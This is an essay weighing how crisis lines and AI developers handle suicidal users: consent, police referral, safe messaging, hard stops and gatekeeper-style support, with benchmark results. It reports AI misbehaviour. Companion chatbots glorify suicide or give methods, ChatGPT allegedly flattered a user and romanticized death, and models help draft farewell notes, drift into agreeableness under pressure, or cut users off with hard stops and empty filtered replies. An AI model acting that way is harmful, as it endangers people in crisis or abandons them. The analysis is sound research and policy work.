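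Volunteers can act on these exceptions only if they know who or where the caller is, and they cannot see callers' phone numbers. According to Samaritans' *Privacy Statement*, updated in November 2025, the central charity collects the numbers but masks them, and unmasks them only through a documented process, such as after a police request. Tracing is unusual among British helplines, according to the guidance for student volunteers in Nightline Association's *Suicide calls*. A caller to Samaritans who does not want a visit can usually avoid one by not saying where they are, but withholding their location is much less reliable with 988.

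Other British charities set different limits on acting without consent. CALM's *Helpline confidentiality policy* allows staff to do so when a suicide attempt is under way, but only if the person has already disclosed the information emergency services need. The Listening Place, which offers regular sessions with volunteers, by default shares what visitors say only with their permission and at their request.

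A 988 counselor has to judge how close the danger is, whereas a Samaritans volunteer has to judge whether the caller can still decide. A lucid adult who calmly refuses help while intending to die very soon would meet 988's conditions for a forced rescue, but apparently not Samaritans'. Samaritans' approach is close to Feinberg's soft paternalism and has the same weakness, because a volunteer who thinks that no rational person would want to die could apply the exception for callers who can't decide to every suicidal caller.

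Loss of consciousness is a harder case for anyone who believes in self-determination. If a caller clearly refuses an ambulance and then passes out, Samaritans may call one. A strict defender of consent would say that the refusal still stands, just as doctors must respect a valid advance refusal of treatment. Defenders of intervention can reply that the volunteer has had no chance to check whether the caller's refusal was valid.

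### Szasz against coercive prevention

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz went further than any of these charities. In *The Case Against Suicide Prevention* (1986) and *Fatal Freedom* (1999), he argued that suicide is something a person does for reasons, not a symptom of an illness. He concluded that doctors have no special authority over it, and that when they confine someone to prevent it, they use the power of the state to enforce a moral view. He objected to force, but not to persuasion or to treatment for people who want it.

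Much of this argument depends on his view that mental illnesses are not really illnesses, which most psychiatrists and philosophers reject. If severe depression can distort a person's judgment as a fever can, a doctor who restrains a depressed patient is not merely imposing a moral view.

But one can drop this part of the theory and still accept much of the conclusion. Having an illness does not show that a person cannot make a particular decision. People with depression marry, make wills and refuse medication, and their legal capacity to do so generally depends on whether they can understand and weigh the decision at hand. A defender of forced rescue therefore needs to show that the illness has impaired this ability.

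### Competent decisions to die and legal assisted dying

A few true examples are enough to show that some decisions to die are competent. The clearest come from medicine, where a competent adult may refuse life-saving treatment and doctors must respect the refusal even if they think it foolish. If such a person can competently accept death, it is hard to maintain that wanting to die proves incompetence. Refusing treatment may well differ morally from killing oneself, but that difference does not obviously affect whether the person is able to decide.

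The assisted-dying laws of Oregon and the Netherlands support the same point more directly, because both presuppose that a person can want to die and be competent. Oregon's law, in force since 1997, lets some terminally ill adults ask a doctor for help to die, and requires two doctors to find the patient capable of deciding. Since 2002, Dutch law has allowed assisted dying for unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, which can include psychiatric suffering.

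Assisted dying laws let doctors act only after they have examined the patient and confirmed that the request is voluntary. Nobody has done this for a stranger on the phone, so the laws don't imply that a crisis line should accept a caller's refusal of rescue. A supporter of assisted dying can consistently support holding someone back until they have been assessed. Szasz opposed physician-assisted suicide because it gives doctors the power to decide whose wish to die is acceptable.

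### Whether a stranger can establish competence

The most serious reply to the consent-only view comes from soft paternalists, who argue that a counselor cannot tell in a few minutes on the phone which callers are competent. Wrongly leaving someone to die is worse than wrongly sending an ambulance.

Uncertainty about whether a caller can decide for themselves can also count against intervening. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people in England and Wales must assume that an adult can make a decision unless shown otherwise, and must not infer incapacity from an unwise decision. By that standard, a counselor who cannot tell should leave the choice with the caller. The presumption works well for ordinary decisions, which people can usually reconsider, but it is less convincing when a mistake would be fatal and a short delay might prevent it.

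Trans Lifeline's argument about trust depends on whether a promise never to send help without being asked leads enough people to talk who otherwise would not. The argument does not assume that callers are competent, so it holds even if the reply is correct.

### OpenAI's rule on self-harm and the police

Under OpenAI's August 2025 rule, the company might report threats to others but not self-harm, which resembles the consent-only view. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the same position on self-harm a week later. But according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought it might be "very reasonable" to alert the authorities when a teenager seriously discussed suicide and the parents could not be reached.

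The company has since become firmer about violence. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not specified a target, means or time. For self-harm, the document still describes referring users to help, and it neither repeats nor withdraws the 2025 statement about the police.

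On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. The announcement was about violence, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show whether any of the referrals concerned self-harm. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that there was no earlier figure to compare it with. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced a change to the rule for adults.

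| Organization | When it may bring in authorities without an adult's consent, for that adult's own safety | When it may do so to protect others |
|---|---|---|
| 988 Lifeline | Imminent risk or an attempt in progress | Imminent risk |
| Samaritans | The caller seems unable to decide rationally | Risk of serious physical harm |
| Trans Lifeline | Never | Credible threat, or where child-abuse law requires it |
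| OpenAI | No police referral, under its 2025 statement | Imminent threat of serious physical harm |

### Whether the asymmetry is justified

Privacy alone cannot justify OpenAI treating threats to others differently from suicide risk, because a conversation about killing someone else is just as private as one about killing oneself. Mill offers a reason to override privacy only when someone else is at risk, because the potential victim has not agreed to the danger, while a competent adult may be entitled to decide about their own life. Samaritans and Trans Lifeline draw a similar distinction.

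California's courts have also distinguished danger to others from danger to oneself. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist may have to take steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenberg*, an appeals court declined to extend this into a duty to warn the parents of a patient at risk of suicide, partly because confidentiality is important in treatment. Therapists still owe suicidal patients ordinary professional care.

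AI assistants also operate at a different scale from crisis lines. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If it referred one in a thousand of them to the police, it would make about 15,600 referrals a quarter, more than 70 times the minimum it reported for the third quarter of 2026. This is a reason for caution about police referral, though a company could still refer a much smaller number of people by choosing only the clearest cases.

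Mill's reason applies only to people who are able to decide. Someone may tell ChatGPT that they have already hurt themselves and then become incoherent. A Samaritans volunteer who knew the person's address could call an ambulance, but OpenAI's published rule has no comparable exception, even though the company may hold account details that would help find them. This difference is much harder to defend when the user is incoherent than when they are a lucid adult. A reviewer has less to go on from text than from a voice, but that is a reason for a narrow exception rather than none.

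Trans Lifeline's argument about trust gives OpenAI only limited support. A promise not to call the police can make people more candid only if they know about it. Trans Lifeline's operators can give callers that assurance when they ask, whereas OpenAI put its rule in a blog post. Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT before OpenAI published the rule, so it could not have made her more willing to talk.

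## The case for limiting what is said and referring people to crisis lines

A company that won't send rescuers to users still has to decide what its assistant says. It can follow safe messaging, the advice experts have given journalists for decades on how to report suicides without prompting more deaths. For an AI assistant, this means withholding information about methods, never making death sound attractive, and telling people where to find help. Safe messaging requires much less of a company than rescue does, because nobody has to judge whether a user is about to die.

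### What the guidelines ask for

The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention publish an international version of the guidelines, *Preventing suicide* (2023), which lists six things media professionals should do and eight they should avoid. Under these guidelines, journalists should not describe the method or name the place, because vulnerable readers may copy such details. They also should not lead with the story, print the contents of a note, reduce a death to a single cause such as a breakup, or use language that romanticizes suicide or presents it as a solution to problems. WHO wants every story to include accurate information about where to get help, preferably at the beginning, and encourages stories about people who got through a crisis.

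WHO recommends naming only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm people or leave them unsure whom to contact. It also rejects the belief that talking about suicide encourages it, since an open conversation can give someone time to reconsider. An assistant that refuses to discuss suicide at all is therefore stricter than WHO's guidelines.

### Evidence that reports can cause imitation

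Researchers call the rise in suicides that follows prominent reports of suicide the Werther effect. Werther, the hero of a 1774 novel by Goethe, dies by suicide. Suicides followed the novel's publication, and several European countries banned it. The first systematic evidence came two centuries later, when the sociologist David Phillips compared months when a suicide made the front page in the United States with months when none did. Suicides rose significantly in 26 of the 33 months with such a story over a 20-year period.

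More than 100 studies have followed. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues pooled the better ones in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (*BMJ*, 2020). They included only studies that counted deaths before and after reports of real suicides, with a follow-up of two months or less. Suicides rose by 13% after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. The review found no clear association for reports about suicide in general.

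None of these studies could assign news stories at random, so other events might explain part of the increase. But some details are hard to explain without imitation. After one celebrity's suicide in Austria, suicides rose more in regions where more people got the newspaper that had covered the death. The rise usually peaks within three days and levels off within about two weeks. WHO adds that the rise isn't followed by a matching fall, which would be expected if the reports had only hastened deaths that were going to happen anyway.

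An increase of this size barely changes any one reader's risk, but it adds up to many deaths across a country. Researchers estimated that 1,841 more people than expected died by suicide in the United States in the five months from August 2014, when a famous actor died and the media covered his death sensationally.

### Evidence that stories of coping protect people

The opposite effect is named after Papageno, a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to end his life when others remind him of alternatives. In 2010, researchers found that suicides fell in areas where many readers had seen newspaper stories about people who had coped with a crisis.

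This claim is easier to test than imitation because researchers can ethically show people a story that may help them. According to WHO, eight randomized trials have found protective effects from materials about coping, such as videos and educational websites. A meta-analysis of trials found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. That is stronger causal evidence than the newspaper studies, but it concerns thoughts, not deaths.

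The most striking result on deaths comes from a hip-hop song whose title was the phone number of the American crisis line. During the 34 days when the song got the most public attention, the line received over 9,000 more calls than expected, an increase of 6.9%, and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a decrease of 5.5%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants assistants to refer people to crisis lines, but the song also told the story of someone who calls and recovers, so the result does not show what the number would have done by itself.

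### Whether guidelines reduce suicides

Even if some reports cause deaths, guidelines can prevent those deaths only if journalists follow the advice. The classic success was in Vienna, where reporters had sensationalized suicides in one public setting. After experts introduced guidelines in 1987, the coverage became more restrained. WHO credits the change with a 75% fall in suicides in that setting and a 20% fall in the city as a whole. The fall in that setting is plausible evidence of less imitation, but the citywide fall is harder to attribute to the guidelines because a city's suicide rate changes for many reasons.

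Later results are less impressive. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, media items were 33% more likely to leave out the suicide method and 56% more likely to educate the public accurately. Only three studies, one from Austria and two from Canada, measured suicide deaths. Their combined estimate was a 3% fall, with an uncertainty range from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Results were best in Austria, particularly in regions where journalists had worked closely with the experts, while some Canadian journalists opposed the guidelines.

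Editors can ignore media guidelines, but an AI developer can train a model to follow a rule and check thousands of its replies before release. The weak results for media guidelines may therefore understate what the same rules could achieve in an assistant that followed them.

### The rules AI developers have adopted

By February 2026, every major developer that Saltz and Leibowicz reviewed, except China's DeepSeek, had a public policy on suicide and self-harm. Most agreed on showing crisis resources but differed on whether the model should say anything more.

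Google's guidelines for the Gemini app prohibit instructions for suicide or self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz report that when Google's system classifies a message as likely to concern either, it redirects the user to crisis information instead of continuing the conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also forbids encouraging or enabling self-harm, but under it the assistant should not change the subject or leave the conversation quickly. Anthropic uses a classifier, a program that checks for signs of suicide or self-harm, to decide when to show Claude's users a banner with crisis resources.

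Other businesses also build these models into their products, such as tutoring or customer-service apps, and give them their own instructions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that whatever those instructions are, Claude should point users to emergency services or give them basic safety information when life is at risk. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ranks its self-harm rule above a business's instructions. Google's app guidelines cover only its own product, and Google does not appear to have published a comparable rule for businesses that build on Gemini. Meta supplies a filter that recognizes suicide and self-harm content, but developers who use its Llama models decide whether to turn it on.

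Such a minimum matters because products that other businesses build on these models may not have a banner. The research organization Transluce compared developers' own chatbot apps with the APIs that other businesses use and found that, apart from the banners, the models were not generally safer in the apps.

### What California and New York require

Two states have made part of safe messaging compulsory for companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain something like a personal relationship with the user. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer that user to a crisis service such as 988. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

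California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Operators may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites and, from July 2027, report each year how many referral notices they issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

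Neither law requires the chatbot to end the conversation, but California's might encourage it, because a cautious lawyer could decide that this is the surest way to prevent content about suicide. The annual report will also show how often an operator displayed a notice, but not whether the notice led people to seek help.

Both laws clearly cover apps such as Replika and Character.AI, where users talk to a character. It is less clear when they cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which many people use for work but some treat as a friend.

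### How well general assistants comply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, is the most detailed recent test. It ran 25 models through 718 simulated conversations. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages and, for each conversation, finalized a list of about ten things that a good final reply should do. Three AI judges scored the replies. On a sample, the judges agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

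The models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving help. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those for not moralizing, but only 70.3% of those for directing people to resources and 46.0% of those for de-escalating the crisis. The models scored about the same as the danger increased, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning to act and 71.9% when the user was already acting.

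In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one step involving resources that the clinicians wanted. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77.0% named a crisis line or emergency service. The more common problem was advice that was incomplete or too general for the person's situation. If the sample is representative, models that fully recognized a crisis offered no route to human help in about 2% of conversations, and no route in the final reply in about 6%.

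Training might not easily close the remaining gap, because the models' judgments tended to differ from the clinicians'. The researchers showed each model its own reply, which had failed a criterion, next to one that met it, without identifying either. The models mostly chose their own replies, and when the missing step concerned resources, they often justified leaving it out.

The models may sometimes be right. Longer replies scored higher, and the leading model's median reply was 747 words, more than twice the typical length. WHO worries that a long list of services can overwhelm a newspaper reader, and someone in crisis may find 747 words on a phone even harder to use. The test scores a reply on the items it covers and doesn't measure whether the user would take any of them in.

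### How companion apps compare

Companion apps do far worse. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRROR-Eval, a test by a team from Singapore's media regulator and the research organization FAR.AI. The team collected 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. An AI model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. A second model checked the chatbots' replies for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as glorifying suicide, supplying methods and isolating the person from others.

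| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behavior |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Liao and colleagues found that crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general assistants. When the simulated user was planning suicide, 70.8% of the companion-app conversations included at least one reply that glorified or normalized suicide, urged the user to act, or gave harmful instructions. Grok recognized the danger in 85.0% of conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harm.

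The exact percentages depend on a single AI judge. Six experts approved its definitions, but the study does not report checking its verdicts against theirs. One of the nine behaviors is substituting for professional care, which is hard to avoid for an app that offers a character called "Therapist". Still, neither problem seems large enough to explain the wide gap between Character.AI and Claude.

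The results also raise doubts about whether the state laws are working. Liao and colleagues tested the products between May and July 2026, after both laws had taken effect, and a referral is the one thing both laws plainly require. Companies may have shown more referrals to users in New York and California than to testers in Singapore. If so, the apps are able to give referrals but don't give them everywhere.

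### Fiction, farewell notes and the Gordon lawsuit

Recognizing a suicide method in a reply is fairly easy, but judging whether the reply romanticizes death is harder, because novels, songs and poems have long done so and adults may reasonably want help writing them. In September 2025, Sam Altman wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with teenagers even in creative writing.

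An adult who asks for help with creative writing may really be writing about themselves. Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models and reported in August 2026 that the newer ones almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. But they would still help with creative writing when details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped write farewell notes. Transluce found that many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task.

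A lawsuit over the death of Austin Gordon makes a similar allegation about an older model. *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) reports that Gordon died in October 2025, aged 40, and that his mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI the following January. She alleges that the company made ChatGPT excessively flattering and humanlike, and gave it a memory that deepened its intimacy with her son. According to the complaint, ChatGPT called itself his "digital father". Press reports at the time said she also accused ChatGPT of romanticizing death, in part by turning a children's book he loved into a lullaby about dying.

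If that is true, ChatGPT broke the norm more seriously than a newspaper normally could. The WHO warns that imitation is more likely when readers see themselves in the person who died. A journalist can only guess what readers will identify with, but an assistant can base a text on what one person has told it.

Other messages that Cole quotes would not break any of WHO's rules. After a breakup, ChatGPT told Gordon, "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do." Gray's complaint is partly about this kind of closeness. Rules for journalists do not cover it, because reporters have no continuing relationship with individual readers.

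### Whether rules for the press suit a conversation

An editor publishes one text for many people and cannot see which of them are at risk. Leaving out the suicide method for everyone makes sense because most readers lose almost nothing and a few may be safer. An assistant answers one person, who has often already shared a good deal about themselves. This difference strengthens the case for some of the rules and weakens it for others.

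The rule on methods applies best to AI assistants, because a person who asks for a method is more likely to be at risk than an average newspaper reader, and an answer could make it easier to act. The 30% figure is not evidence for this, since it measures imitation of a celebrity, and someone who asks an assistant for a method is not imitating a news story. The rule has a bigger drawback in a conversation than in a news report, because a nurse or a novelist may have a good reason to ask. A business that serves clinicians might reasonably want a looser rule for them than for the public.

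The rules on prominence and repetition are relevant even to private chats, because millions of people talk to the same model and it tends to answer similar messages in similar ways. In this respect, a developer is rather like an editor with a very large readership. If the model tends to agree that a user's problems have no solution, it will do so with a great many people at risk.

Stories of coping are harder to transfer to an AI assistant. The materials that have helped people often show someone who has been through a crisis, which an assistant has not. It could pass on other people's stories and match them to the user better than a newspaper could. This might work well, but the trials tested prepared materials, not stories that a chatbot selects or writes during a conversation.

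The biggest difference between a newspaper and an AI assistant is that the assistant's user can reply. A newspaper prints a phone number because it cannot ask readers how they are or find out that the number is no use to them. An assistant can learn that someone has already called and waited for an hour, or is afraid of the police, so it can do more than give the same number again.

### Hard stops

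Some products go further than the guidelines and use a hard stop, a reply that ends or blocks the conversation and shows only crisis resources. Saltz and Leibowicz object that cutting someone off may amount to abandoning them in a crisis, which could itself do harm. They also point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan. They quote McBain and colleagues (2025), who say such referrals may help but ending the conversation there may be "a missed opportunity".

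The objection is strongest for people who have told no one else. If the assistant shows a crisis-line notice and stops responding, they may conclude that the subject is too terrible to discuss, which is the opposite of what WHO wants people to learn. Stopping there also prevents the assistant from asking whether the person has already hurt themselves, which 988 counselors must ask everyone.

The argument for a hard stop is that it is predictable and hard to get wrong. Clinicians can approve the wording once, and every user will then see the same text, with no flattery, invented phone numbers or agreement that life is hopeless. Users also can't gradually talk the system out of its rules, as sometimes happens in long conversations. In a separate part of DistressBench, testers had 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with a small Google model and tried to make it misbehave. They recorded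 at least one violation in 18 of the conversations, most often that the model became too agreeable.

The strength of this defense depends on what the product would otherwise say. In MIRROR-Eval, companion apps averaged about 15 instances of harmful behavior per conversation. For those apps, showing a notice with a phone number after the first mention of suicide would almost certainly be better. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4, and the general assistants usually gave referrals, so ending their conversations would prevent less harm and deprive users of more help.

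The defense also applies only to the wording. The software must still show it at the right time, which is easy to get wrong. One service in DistressBench returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a review on an app maker's website, cites a test in which a health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

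A user can ignore a banner that appears by mistake and keep talking. A mistaken hard stop shuts out someone grieving for a friend or writing a novel, and a person in real danger may learn from it to choose their words more carefully next time. A company that cannot make its chatbot's replies safe still has good reason to accept these drawbacks, but one whose model usually replies well can show the same crisis resources and let the person continue the conversation.

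## The case for AI as a trained helper that stays in the conversation

If an assistant shows a crisis number and lets the person keep talking, its designers must decide what it does next. One proposal is that it should act like an ordinary person with a little training. It would ask about suicide, listen, and try to get the person to accept help from someone better placed to give it. It would not treat the person, as a clinician does, or send emergency responders to their door, as a crisis counselor occasionally does.

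### What gatekeepers learn

The psychologist Paul Quinnett first described QPR ("question, persuade, refer") in 1995 and modeled it on CPR. The course takes one to two hours. According to the QPR Institute's *QPR Theory Paper* (2019), the gatekeepers it trains do not learn to rate how much danger someone is in, because that is a job for professionals.

The question has to be plain. The institute warns against asking "You're not thinking of suicide, are you?", because the person may hear it as a request to take back what they said. The next step, persuasion, begins with listening and has a narrow aim. In the course booklet, *Question. Persuade. Refer*, Quinnett counts it as successful once the person agrees to get some help, for instance by saying yes to "Will you go with me to see a counselor?" The gatekeeper may also ask the person to stay alive until help is available.

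Quinnett designed this step for the "reluctant referral", his term for someone who is unlikely to ask for help, will probably refuse it at first, and needs another person to talk them into it. He adapted the technique from motivational interviewing, a counseling method from addiction treatment that draws out people's own reasons to change. In the best referral, the gatekeeper goes with the person to the appointment. If that is impossible, the gatekeeper gets them to agree to see someone and later checks that they went. Quinnett considers referral the weakest part of QPR because services vary so much from place to place.

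Most research on gatekeeper training measures the trainees, not the people they are supposed to help. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of suicide prevention in high-schools and universities* includes a randomized trial of QPR in which school staff gained a little knowledge and a lot of confidence. But confidence may not change what people do. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers’ cognitions and behaviours* describes a comparison of 238 trained and 172 untrained school staff in Virginia, in which the trained staff questioned and referred fewer potentially suicidal students. Quinnett thinks fear stops many people from asking, and this, at least, should not be a problem for software.

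### When persuasion becomes manipulation

A gatekeeper who says "I want you to live" is openly trying to change someone's mind, and the person can argue or walk away. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, but a useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person understood what the helper was doing and why, and the gatekeeper's statement easily passes it.

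Other parts of QPR are more doubtful. The institute compares the gatekeeper and the suicidal person to two fighter pilots, each trying to decide and act faster than the other. It welcomes the "temporary confusion" that a gatekeeper may cause, because the confusion interrupts the person's plan. A blunt question may confuse someone without being manipulative, but a helper who set out to confuse them would be relying on them not to notice. Gatekeepers also learn to express confidence that the person will survive, partly in the hope that saying so will help make it true. This is honest if the gatekeeper really is confident.

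The person also needs to know what will happen if they say no. Quinnett tells gatekeepers not to promise secrecy and, if persuasion fails, to call people who can arrange involuntary treatment. Someone who does not know this may think they are free to refuse when the helper already plans to override a refusal. An assistant whose developer never calls the police can be more straightforward because its persuasion is not backed by a threat.

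Some things a friend can honestly say would be false coming from an assistant. QPR teaches gatekeepers to say "We'll get through this", but an assistant that may not remember the conversation tomorrow should not promise that. It would be worse for the assistant to claim that it has felt the same despair or that it is heartbroken.

Wording can also influence people without any false statement. Stanford News' *Stanford research could improve counseling on crisis help lines* reports that texters tended to talk more about the future, or more positively, when counselors did so first. A counselor who raises the future because it is worth discussing is not being underhanded. But if a company tested thousands of phrasings on users in crisis and kept whichever moved them most, including appeals to guilt about their children, users could not see what was influencing them. The company could no longer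 defend its wording as open persuasion.

### Safety plans and warm handoffs

Shields, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, list the six parts of a standard safety plan:

1. Signs that suicidal thoughts may be coming on
2. Things the person can do alone to cope
3. People and places that offer distraction
4. People who can help
5. Emergency services and other professional resources
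6. Steps to make the home safer

A hotline number fills in only the fifth of the safety plan's six headings. This is what Saltz and Leibowicz mean when they say that "call 988" is not a safety plan. Most of the plan has to come from the person, because nobody else knows, for example, that their worst nights follow a visit home or that holding the cat calms them down.

Shields and colleagues surveyed 97 staff at Missouri's six 988 centers in 2023 and interviewed 28 of them. On average, staff rated safety planning at least 4.3 out of 5 for being appropriate, feasible and acceptable. The interviews were more mixed. Staff said some callers had nobody to list in the plan, while others grew tense at the words "safety plan" or heard "emergency" and thought of the hospital. Several counselors therefore worked the plan into ordinary conversation without announcing it, and one complained about colleagues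 who read out the template.

The study covers staff opinions, not what happened to callers, and most of the evidence for safety planning comes from patients who already had a relationship with a clinician. An assistant has no queue of other callers, and it can save the plan and bring it up again. But a language model can also produce six plausible answers in seconds, and a plan the person did not write is probably of little use to them.

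Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that warm handoffs, in which the helper makes the connection personally, worked significantly better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. They ask whether a chatbot can make a warm handoff. A chatbot can't walk anyone to a clinic, but it could help someone write the first message to a friend or, with their permission, open a chat with a crisis counselor and pass on a summary so that they don't have to explain everything again.

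### The argument against avoidance

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) make this case most fully in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*. They argue that some chatbots handle crises in ways that protect the developer from lawsuits. These chatbots answer a question about feeling less sad, but respond to a more dangerous question with a refusal or a standard hotline referral. Kaveladze and colleagues accept that this prevents some bad advice, but they object, as critics of hard stops do, that it withdraws support when the person most needs it.

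Kaveladze and colleagues propose modeling chatbots on community helpers such as teachers, religious leaders and peers. The chatbot would ask directly about risk and stay supportive before and during a referral. It would work out a feasible next step with the user, and might help them write a safety plan or practice a call to a crisis line. It would be open about privacy and its own limits, including that trained people are more reliable. It would also recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objected. The proposal covers only adults and older adolescents.

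Their idea of referral is looser than Quinnett's. They quote a 1971 account of gatekeeping that was "against formal referral as a standard operating procedure." Its aim was to find the paths people already use to get help, which might lead one person to a peer-support group and another to help with housing.

Microsoft Research supported the work, and seven of the 14 authors worked for Microsoft during at least part of the writing. Two more work for LivingWorks, which sells suicide-prevention training. These ties matter because Kaveladze and colleagues recommend that governments consider protecting developers from liability if their chatbots follow agreed guidelines. Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, could benefit from such a rule, and LivingWorks could benefit if developers adopted gatekeeper training as a standard. The ties do not make the argument wrong, but the researchers did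 not test whether people in crisis do better with such a chatbot.

### Evidence that conversation helps

The case for staying in the conversation depends partly on whether talking helps, and crisis lines offer some evidence. Gould's *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) covered 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centers. Their suicidality fell significantly during the call, and the 380 whom researchers reached again within three weeks had continued to improve. A companion study, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007), had similar results for 1,617 callers who were in crisis but not suicidal.

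Later studies mostly agree. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, reviewed 24 studies, 16 of them on phone or text services. Distress and suicidal thoughts consistently fell, except in a moderated online peer forum, where 35% of users felt better, 12% felt worse and most of the rest noticed no change. In one American study of follow-up calls, 79% of clients said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves.

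These results are weaker than they sound. People tend to call when they feel worst, so many would have felt somewhat better an hour later without calling. Researchers have rarely had a comparison group, because they cannot ethically turn suicidal callers away. Gould's team also lost touch with about two-thirds of the suicidal callers, who may have fared worse than the rest. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* cites one study in which the urgency of suicidal thoughts fell in only 16% of users, stayed the same in 76% and seemed to rise in 8%.

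How a helper responds seems to matter. In *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, Mishara and Daigle classified the responses of 110 volunteers in 617 calls. The volunteers were fairly directive overall, but callers' depression fell more when a larger share of the responses were nondirective, meaning the volunteer followed the caller's lead. In the 2,611 American calls that Mishara's team later monitored, empathy, respect and working on problems together were associated with better outcomes, but active listening by itself was not. An assistant may therefore need to do more than reflect a person's feelings back to them. These are correlations, though, and may partly reflect that it is easier to be warm toward a caller who is already calming down.

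The best evidence comes from a randomized trial of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a two-day course developed by LivingWorks. Crisis centers received the training in random order, and those still waiting served as a comparison. Gould and Cross, in *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training*, analyzed 1,507 calls from suicidal people to 17 centers in 2008 and 2009. Callers who reached an ASIST-trained counselor were more likely than other callers to be less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call.

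Because the order was random, the training itself probably caused the difference, but it is less clear how. According to *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*, a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, trained counselors were no better at showing empathy, building rapport or letting callers talk, and they did not assess risk more thoroughly.

All of this evidence concerns conversations between people. A caller may feel better because another human stayed up to listen, in which case a chatbot using the same words might not have the same effect.

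### What chatbots do after a refusal

Most people a gatekeeper has to persuade will refuse at first, so a good test of an assistant is what it does after a refusal. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran this test on 17 chatbots from eight companies (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026).

Each chatbot had 150 scripted conversations with a simulated user, who began by expressing a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, saying something like "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", up to ten times. Once the chatbot stopped recommending help, or after the tenth refusal, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

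All 2,550 conversations included a referral, nearly always in the first reply, but the chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending help after a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner, although the change was tiny in the two Claude lines.

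| Chatbot | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Replies after a refusal that asked what made it hard to get help | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 82.7% |
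| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
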